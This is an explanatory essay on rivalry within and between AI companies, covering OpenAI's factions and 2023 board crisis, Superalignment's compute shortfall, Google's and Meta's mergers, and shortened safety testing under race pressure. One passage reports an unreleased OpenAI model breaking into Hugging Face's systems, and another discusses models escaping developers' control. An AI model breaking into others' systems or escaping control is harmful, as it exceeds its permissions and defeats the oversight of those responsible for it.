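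## Rival teams inside AI companies

The chief executive of an AI company has more direct power over rival teams than the secretary of defense had over the armed services. A chief executive can merge two teams or give one team's chips to another, and the losers have no supporters in Congress. But leading AI researchers who lose a dispute can leave, raise roughly a billion dollars, and build their system somewhere else, which the Army officers who lost the argument over the Jupiter missile could not do. Settling a dispute between teams may therefore create a new competitor.

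The best evidence comes from OpenAI, because many of its former leaders testified under oath in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and left its board in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial in 2026, a federal jury sided with OpenAI's Sam Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*). The verdict settled Musk's claims, but not whose account of the company's internal quarrels is right.

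### OpenAI's camps and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In an email to staff that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called its internal camps "tribes". Roughly, one cared most about research, another about safety and a third about building a business. The business side grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of new employees joined, many from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research or safety.

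People could change their minds about these questions while staying in the same job. Achiam (2023), an OpenAI researcher, recalled firmly opposing commercialisation in 2019 because he believed AGI needed extensive safety work before almost any use. Four years later he defended Altman as far from perfect but much better than the likely alternatives. He also disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success.

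Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior posts at OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Drew attributes their departure to differences over how to run an AI company given the technology's rapid progress and risks.

In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and to have its president, Greg Brockman, fired. Sutskever blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In sworn testimony in October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he conceded that he did not know the conditions precisely, though he thought them unfair.

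The two explanations are compatible, since someone who thinks research is dangerous has a good reason to want control of it. But Sutskever was not a neutral witness. The heading in his memo put him and Brockman on one side and Amodei on the other.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman. Sutskever, also a director, voted for the dismissal. He testified that he had considered it for at least a year, but had seen no chance of success until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

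Sutskever accused Altman of lying to his executives and "pitting his execs against one another". For example, he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who later succeeded him as chief scientist, conflicting things about how the company would be run. If he was right, Altman was prolonging contests between factions that he had the authority to settle. Fortune (2026) reports that in the memo Sutskever also blamed Altman's conduct for a loss of trust and productivity. That would mean this kind of rivalry slowed the work, though nobody has quantified the loss.

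Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, made a similar complaint in recorded testimony. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony is weaker confirmation than an independent source's would be, because most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from her, and he did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned.

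One of the memo's accusations was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that autumn, had to go before a board that reviewed the safety of new models. Musk's lawyers alleged at the trial that Altman had released it without a review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place, and said the affair had taught him the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

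Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

It is unclear how far a conflict between safety and product led to Altman's dismissal. The Atlantic reported at the time that Altman and Brockman were encouraging more commercialisation while Sutskever worried about the nonprofit's mission. Yet Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo obtained by The Washington Post that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety practices and was "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that there was "no one single cause", and cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that her fellow director Tasha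 McCauley also spoke of lies and resistance to oversight but tied them to safety, saying the board was losing confidence in its ability to supervise the business just as the stakes were about to rise.

The directors' testimony is mostly about whether they could trust Altman. They disagreed with him about some things, but they acted because they believed they could not rely on what he told them. A board that cannot rely on its chief executive's word cannot judge a dispute over pace or precautions, because it depends on the chief executive to tell it what the teams are doing.

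Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, though Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and others. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

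That weekend the remaining directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders, including the Amodeis, would have come back to OpenAI to run it. By Sutskever's account, the other directors were much more supportive than he was, Toner most of all, but the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever then changed sides and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal.

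Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion. His criticism of Altman is somewhat more believable because he could lose money by damaging the company, but that doesn't make his second-hand evidence any stronger.

### The promise of a fifth of the compute

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that the company would devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

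The wording has more than one meaning. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. It also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's supply was growing. Suppose that supply was 100 units in the first year and doubled every year after that. The team's share of all the company's compute would then have been:

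| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total supply | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Team gets 20 units a year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Team gets 5 units a year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% |

Even on the generous reading, a promise that sounds like a fifth of the company's computing power shrinks to a fortieth.

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's leaders divided compute among teams every quarter, and researchers with a new project could ask for extra, or "flex", compute between budgets. The sources said that Superalignment's leaders repeatedly asked for more and that management routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who took part in the decisions. She helped turn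 down requests from Sutskever's team but also helped him build a case against Altman, which makes it hard to sort OpenAI's leaders into a safety faction and a product faction.

These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. Five said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, but the sixth said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. The shortage itself is well supported, since Leike complained publicly of "struggling for compute" when he resigned in May 2024.

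It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The team lasted less than a year, and if the promise meant 5 per cent a year, or most of the compute at the end, OpenAI would not yet have owed the full amount. But it disbanded the team with three years of the commitment left. The company later maintained that it was keeping the commitment, which Altman described as covering safety work across the company. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, it reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent systems and listed the safety of current products as separate work.

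An AI company has a nearly fixed amount of compute within a quarter. A chip running an alignment experiment can't also train a new product, so when one team gets more compute, another gets less. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors describe the same situation among firms that share a pool of resources. Managers have to weigh a product that customers are waiting for against research whose benefits may be years away, and the case for the product is more obvious.

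A company's total compute can grow over several years, because successful products attract money for more chips. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defended OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure on these grounds. If commercial success triples a company's compute from 100 units to 300 while the safety team's share falls from 5 per cent to 2, the safety team's compute rises from 5 units to 6, while everyone else's rises from 95 to 294. Whether the safety team is better off depends on how much harder the new models are to make safe, and the extra unit would do little to reassure anyone worried about capability outrunning safety.

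Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, rejected part of Altman's argument at the trial. She accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of compute but said the mission did not necessarily need it. OpenAI dissolved her team at the end of 2024 and offered its members other jobs. She left because she saw no place in the company for the work she wanted to do.

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by writing that safety work should rely on rigorous testing of models under development, and they put less weight on theories about future ones. At the trial, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, described separate groups for safeguards, dangerous capabilities and alignment. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI and that, according to Kolter, other teams now do some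 of the two dissolved teams' research. This answers the charge that OpenAI abandoned safety altogether, but not Leike's complaint about compute and priorities, because a large safety staff can still lack computing power.

### When the losers leave

Leike and Sutskever resigned from OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more of the company's safety researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman, who, like Leike, went to Anthropic. Murati left in September and later founded her own company, Thinking Machines Lab.

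Leike left in protest, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever testified that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. His start-up, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion by the time Fortune (2024) reported on the departures that September.

A team's exit may slow development at first. Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance, told Fortune (2023) during the board crisis that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation, provided one believed that keeping everyone together had great value. A founder has to hire a team, buy compute and rebuild software that the old employer already has. Over the longer term, an exit can speed development up. The Amodeis' group had competed for a share of one budget at OpenAI. After leaving, it raised money from its own investors, and OpenAI gained a competitor with its own chips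 and customers. No common manager can now order the two groups to share results or one of them to wait.

When the researchers most worried about safety leave an AI company, fewer people remain to object to a hasty release, but those who left can set stricter rules at a company they control. The new company must keep up with the old one, or its example will have little influence.

A threat to leave can also decide a quarrel before anyone goes. In November 2023 the staff's threat reversed the board's decision within days. When the safety researchers left six months later, OpenAI reassigned the rest of their team. The staff who threatened to leave in November were most of the company and had a single destination with plenty of compute. The Superalignment team numbered about 25, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in June 2024 that most of OpenAI's employees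 seemed content and that outsiders still wanted jobs there. Exit therefore gives the most power to the faction whose loss would hurt the company most, and that faction may not have the best argument.

Departing OpenAI employees also had to either sign an agreement not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned, Kahn reports. After journalists revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision, was embarrassed by it, and would have it changed. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Even so, the threat could have kept researchers who believed it from disclosing the faults that a rival company or a regulator most needed to know about.

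### Google merges Brain and DeepMind

Google had two leading AI laboratories for nine years. It built Google Brain itself and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In *Google merges DeepMind and Brain*, Dunn (2023) writes that people saw the two teams as rivals. Both teams hired from the same small group of researchers and needed the same kind of chips.

The two groups' language models show a possible drawback and a possible benefit of keeping the teams separate. In March 2022, DeepMind's researchers published results from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and reported that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. Within about a week, Google's other researchers announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but little more than half as much training text as Chinchilla.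 DeepMind's findings implied that Google could have got better results from the same chips by training a smaller model on more text. A single laboratory might have avoided this mistake, but without a second team it might also have failed to discover it.

Competition from other companies led Google to end the rivalry between its Brain and DeepMind laboratories by merging them in April 2023. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, led the new unit, Google DeepMind. In a note to staff (Google DeepMind, 2023), he said the laboratories needed to move faster, collaborate more closely and simplify decisions, and that the merger would combine their talent with Google's computing power. Google said the merger would "significantly accelerate" its progress. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described it as the company's latest attempt to avoid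 falling behind, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Brain, became chief scientist. According to The Next Web, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Dean's first major project would be a series of models able to handle several kinds of data. Google announced the first of them, Gemini, that December, less than eight months after the merger.

That speed makes it unlikely that the reorganisation seriously delayed Google, but it is weaker evidence that the merger sped the company up. Hassabis mentions in his note that the leaders had already been coordinating for months, and after ChatGPT, Google's researchers would have had more chips and more attention from the top however they were organised. Pooling compute probably helped most, because two half-sized training runs cannot produce what one full-sized run can. Google also lost the independent check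 that DeepMind had provided in 2022, though that loss is harder to measure. It set up a scientific board drawn from both organisations to oversee research, but people who share one board and one flagship model have less reason to prove each other wrong.

### Meta's superintelligence group

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also had two AI groups. FAIR, founded in 2013 under Yann LeCun, did long-term research, and from 2023 a separate group built the Llama models for the company's products. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. That June Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He chose Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang had joined from Scale AI when Meta bought 49 per cent of that company for about $14 billion.

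By August Meta had divided the new organisation into four groups: a small laboratory to train the largest models, FAIR, a product team and an infrastructure team. In October it cut about 600 jobs across the last three groups but none in the small laboratory. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. LeCun, who had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI, announced in November that he was leaving to found a company that would take a different approach.

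The merger did not end the disputes over priorities. The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported in December 2025 that two of Meta's senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted Wang's group to train its new model on Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang reportedly replied that the group should first catch up with OpenAI and Google. The same choice between what a business can use now and what a laboratory wants to build had divided OpenAI, but at Meta the researchers wanted more capability, and safety was not the issue.

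The group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after it began. Meta said it could now match Llama 4 with less than a tenth of the compute. Any such improvement may not have come from the merger, because Zuckerberg had also hired researchers from competitors on very high pay and increased spending on chips. The reorganisation led to months of upheaval and the loss of LeCun, whose rival approach Meta no longer has inside the company.

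### Tencent's deliberate duplication

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has often done the opposite and let several teams build the same product, a practice known in China as horse racing. In 2010 more than one of its teams began work on a messaging app for smartphones. The group in Guangzhou that ran the company's email service built the winning app, which Tencent released in January 2011 as Weixin, known abroad as WeChat. Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, wrote in 2012 that a company should tolerate some failure and moderate waste and encourage internal competition. In 2018 two of Tencent's studios released rival mobile versions of the same shooting game.

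WeChat's success is a good argument for letting teams duplicate each other's work. Tencent already owned QQ, China's dominant messaging service, whose managers had reason to fear a replacement. A team with no existing product to protect was freer to build one. People remember WeChat and forget the many teams that lost, which makes duplication look more successful than it was. But it did not need to succeed often, because a small team working on an app for a few months costs little compared with losing the market to another company.

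Frontier models meet few of these conditions. A full training run may need most of a company's chips, so two at once can leave neither with enough. Customers also cannot easily tell which of two models is safer, whereas Tencent could let them choose the better app within months. Duplication makes more sense for small experiments, where a second team costs little and can catch an error before the company commits its chips to one large run.

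## The race between American AI companies

In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By 2021 the company had a chatbot, LaMDA, but did not offer it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had much the same staff, chips and models in December as in November, so its reaction is the closest thing in this history to a before-and-after test of a domestic rival's effect.

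OpenAI released ChatGPT partly in response to a rival. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, trained the first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and held back a public release, partly to avoid speeding up the field. The Atlantic reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot reached OpenAI that autumn, and that in November OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch their own within weeks. If so, Anthropic's restraint gained little time, because OpenAI hurried merely on the suspicion that Anthropic had a chatbot.

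### Google's emergency

Jeff Dean told a staff meeting in December 2022 that Google was moving more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC. That caution did not last, and The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai recalls Google’s ‘code red’ moment as ChatGPT shook the company* dates the company's "code red" to within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* cites a New York Times report that Pichai had upended the work of many groups and reassigned teams to AI products. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reports that the company also asked its founders, Page and Brin, for help, though both had stepped back in 2019.

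The clearest evidence that Google was reacting to OpenAI is an internal memo asking one team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT", which Fortune (2023) quotes from CNBC. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google.

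Google also changed how much risk it would accept. The New York Times saw a January 2023 presentation that described a recalibration of that level and a "green lane" to speed up approvals. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled her team's risk assessment, which found that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions, had added more risks to the list, and had not made the launch decision alone.

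This is good evidence that a rival changed what Google released and how carefully. It is weaker evidence that a rival changed Google's research, since LaMDA already existed. A company can release a product months earlier by publishing what it already has.

### Release dates and testing

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company timing a launch to beat a rival. OpenAI announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to pre-empt Google, and that safety staff had nine days to test the model and no time to double-check the results. A later analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

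In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI as Google's Gemini models gained on ChatGPT. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) points out that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier. Altman's memo postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in preparation for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Her account is consistent with competition from Google affecting the last few weeks of work on the model but having little effect on the rest.

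Foreign rivals can have the same effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, Altman welcomed the competition and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI and Anthropic released competing coding models within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, but this coincidence means little because a company can move an announcement by a few minutes without shortening its safety tests.

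There is also evidence that testing periods have shortened over time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI revised its main safety policy shortly after these reports. OpenAI says that automated tests do more in less time. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that more frequent releases need tests that can keep up with them, with slower and deeper studies to check that the quick tests work. Testing time is an imperfect measure of care, but automated tests check only for faults their designers thought of.

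Google has had a similar lapse. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. Companies do sometimes delay a release. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model that anyone could download, saying it needed more safety tests, and OpenAI released it in August. A company cannot withdraw such a model after release, which gives even a hurried company a strong reason to wait.

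In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody added new precautions. These estimates are opinions, and the category includes races between states as well as companies.

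### Money, staff and chips

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the largest in the industry, began partly out of fear of Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about how far the company was behind Google in training large models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as the reason he wanted to invest in OpenAI, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the next month. The email later became public in an antitrust case against Google. Scott wrote it more than three years before ChatGPT was released, so the race for investment began well before the public noticed it.

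Companies have also used the race to pitch investors. In a 2023 investor document obtained by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That has not happened among the leaders, as the research group Epoch AI rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly equal by November 2026.

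Google and Meta raised their spending for a related reason. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai of Google told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that investing too little was a bigger risk than misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and around $400 billion in 2025. Customer demand explains part of the increase, but a company that expected no competitor could have waited to see how much demand there was.

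The contest for staff intensified in June 2025, when Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. After several researchers left for Meta, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff it felt "as if someone has broken into our home" and that leaders were reviewing pay. Hiring from a competitor can speed up a company that is behind, even though it doesn't increase the total number of researchers, because the new staff know which experiments have already failed elsewhere. It also slows the company they leave.

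Companies also sometimes withhold their products from one another. That same month, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd and that Anthropic was short of compute.

Yet these rivals also do business with each other. OpenAI rents computing power from Google. Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic by early 2025, and that October it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips. Google's stake should make it less hostile to Anthropic, but it also lets a smaller competitor stay in the race.

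### What a company may do if a rival is reckless

Each of the three leading companies has a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards required for a model that has them. All three policies also address the possibility that a competitor will use weaker safeguards.

| Policy | What the rival does | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards for that danger, under three conditions |
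| Google, April 2026 | Offers a similarly capable model with few safeguards | May judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Is clearly not close to a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Can show, along with every other close competitor, that it has contained the risk | Must match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |

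OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this. It may then adjust only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other company. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was among the critics Fortune (2025) quoted when OpenAI announced the clause.

The reasoning behind the clause is sounder for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one unguarded model, a second adds little danger. But a model that might escape its developers' control adds a separate danger, however badly the rival's model behaves. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) partly reflects this difference. It lets Google consider other companies' models when judging the risk of misuse, but the corresponding passage on AI that does AI research has no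 such allowance for releases. OpenAI's clause covers every danger the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

Google's allowance is also looser in that it does not require Google to announce that it is relying on a rival's weakness, or to remain safer than that rival. Google may consider a model well enough protected against theft if its security matches that of similar models. If every company used its competitors' security as its standard, that rule would give none of them a reason to improve first.

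Anthropic's policy changed the most. The first version, from 2023 and quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026, in a revision that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as the most significant yet. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

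Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Polborn's model, in which only the loosest restrictions matter, supports the first claim. Gan's model supports it less well, since one company's restraint still yields roughly a quarter of the benefit of a common rule. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

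Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic (2026) also explains that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that a company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards without government help. A footnote in the October 2024 version of its policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to regulate. The company is therefore not quite right to say that its older policy applied regardless of what competitors did.

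The new commitments to delay may seldom apply. They cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the second test, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already had. But one commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, which it could hardly have had when OpenAI's best model was about as capable as its own. The other requires strong evidence that all close competitors are safe, so one careless company is enough to prevent it from applying. Anthropic also states an intention, rather than a commitment, to strongly consider pausing in other cases.

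In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and that another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document when it made the disclosure. The article does not blame a rival, but it shows that a company moving this quickly can reach a risk level before deciding what safeguards that level requires.

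### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes how this works through recruiting:

1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice.
2. A candidate with several offers chooses Anthropic because of it.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the other companies so.
4. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

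Amodei says this works almost without fail, and sometimes with customers and the press too, but he names no particular case and is describing the success of his own strategy. The mechanism is plausible because leading researchers are scarce and expensive, as Meta's offers showed. However, it can only spread practices that candidates can see and care about. A researcher choosing between jobs will probably know whether a company publishes a safety policy, but not how long it tested its last model.

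Competitors' documents are better evidence, because a company has little reason to give its rivals credit they don't deserve. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that it adopted two kinds of report that parallel Anthropic's, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. It also credits a Meta framework with helping to shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

Safety policies spread widely among AI developers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind was third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Anthropic counts their spread as a success, along with laws in California and New York and a European code that require similar documents.

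Governments are partly responsible for the spread of these frameworks. Britain asked leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, and the remaining nine companies on METR's list published theirs afterward. Competition may explain why the first few companies published early, but public promises to governments probably did more to persuade the rest.

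Loopholes could spread in the same way. OpenAI added its clause about reckless rivals six months after Anthropic's footnote on the same subject, and Google has since adopted similar reasoning. There is no proof that any company copied another, but a company that wants more freedom can point to a competitor that already has it.

Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. It delayed the early Claude, for example. Nobody has published a full assessment that weighs such delays against the pressure Anthropic's later models put on other companies.

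### How fast AI is advancing, and why

A race that speeds up development should show in measures of progress. Three of the most useful are:

- **Time horizon**, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found it doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks in November 2026.
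- **Pretraining loss**, how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found the figure falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.
- **The Epoch Capabilities Index**, which merges many tests into one scale. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's leading model reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

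Loss and capability scores don't measure the same thing. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not capture this stage at all. The capability indexes also show no break as sharp as the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

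The break may also have a more mundane explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong contributor gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This is one person's interpretation of public hints, but it fits the date of the break. If it is right, OpenAI fell behind on this measure during some of the most intense competition in its history, and part of its later speed came from catching up.

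The most direct study of causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, and the rest from added chips, staff and other factors.

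Outsiders cannot fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI, by contrast, published its loss figures. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

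Rivalry's contribution to the acceleration cannot be counted separately from those of chips and AI assistance, because rivalry would work through them, by making companies buy more chips and hand more research to AI sooner. The race was already intense when the slower period in METR's comparison began in March 2024, and GPT-4o's nine days of testing came after that. Rivalry was strong in both periods, so it does not explain by itself why the second was twice as fast. The more likely cause is that models became good enough to do much of the research. Rivalry then made it harder for any company to decline to use them.

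Training compute shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The trend was well established before ChatGPT, and before most of these companies were competing for the public's attention. But it has become far more expensive to sustain. By Epoch's figures, the cost of the largest training runs rose about 2.4-fold a year from 2016, or tenfold roughly every two and a half years. Without rivals, a company might well have delayed the next tenfold increase at some point. The documents from Microsoft, Google and Meta suggest that fear of falling behind helped to sustain spending, although they cannot show how much the companies would have spent anyway.

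### Competition inside China

Chinese companies have raced each other at least as hard, often on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model at a very low price. Within weeks ByteDance undercut the market, Alibaba cut some prices by as much as 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its models free. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, later said he had not meant to start a price war. In January 2025 Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of the country is on holiday, and compared it with DeepSeek's.

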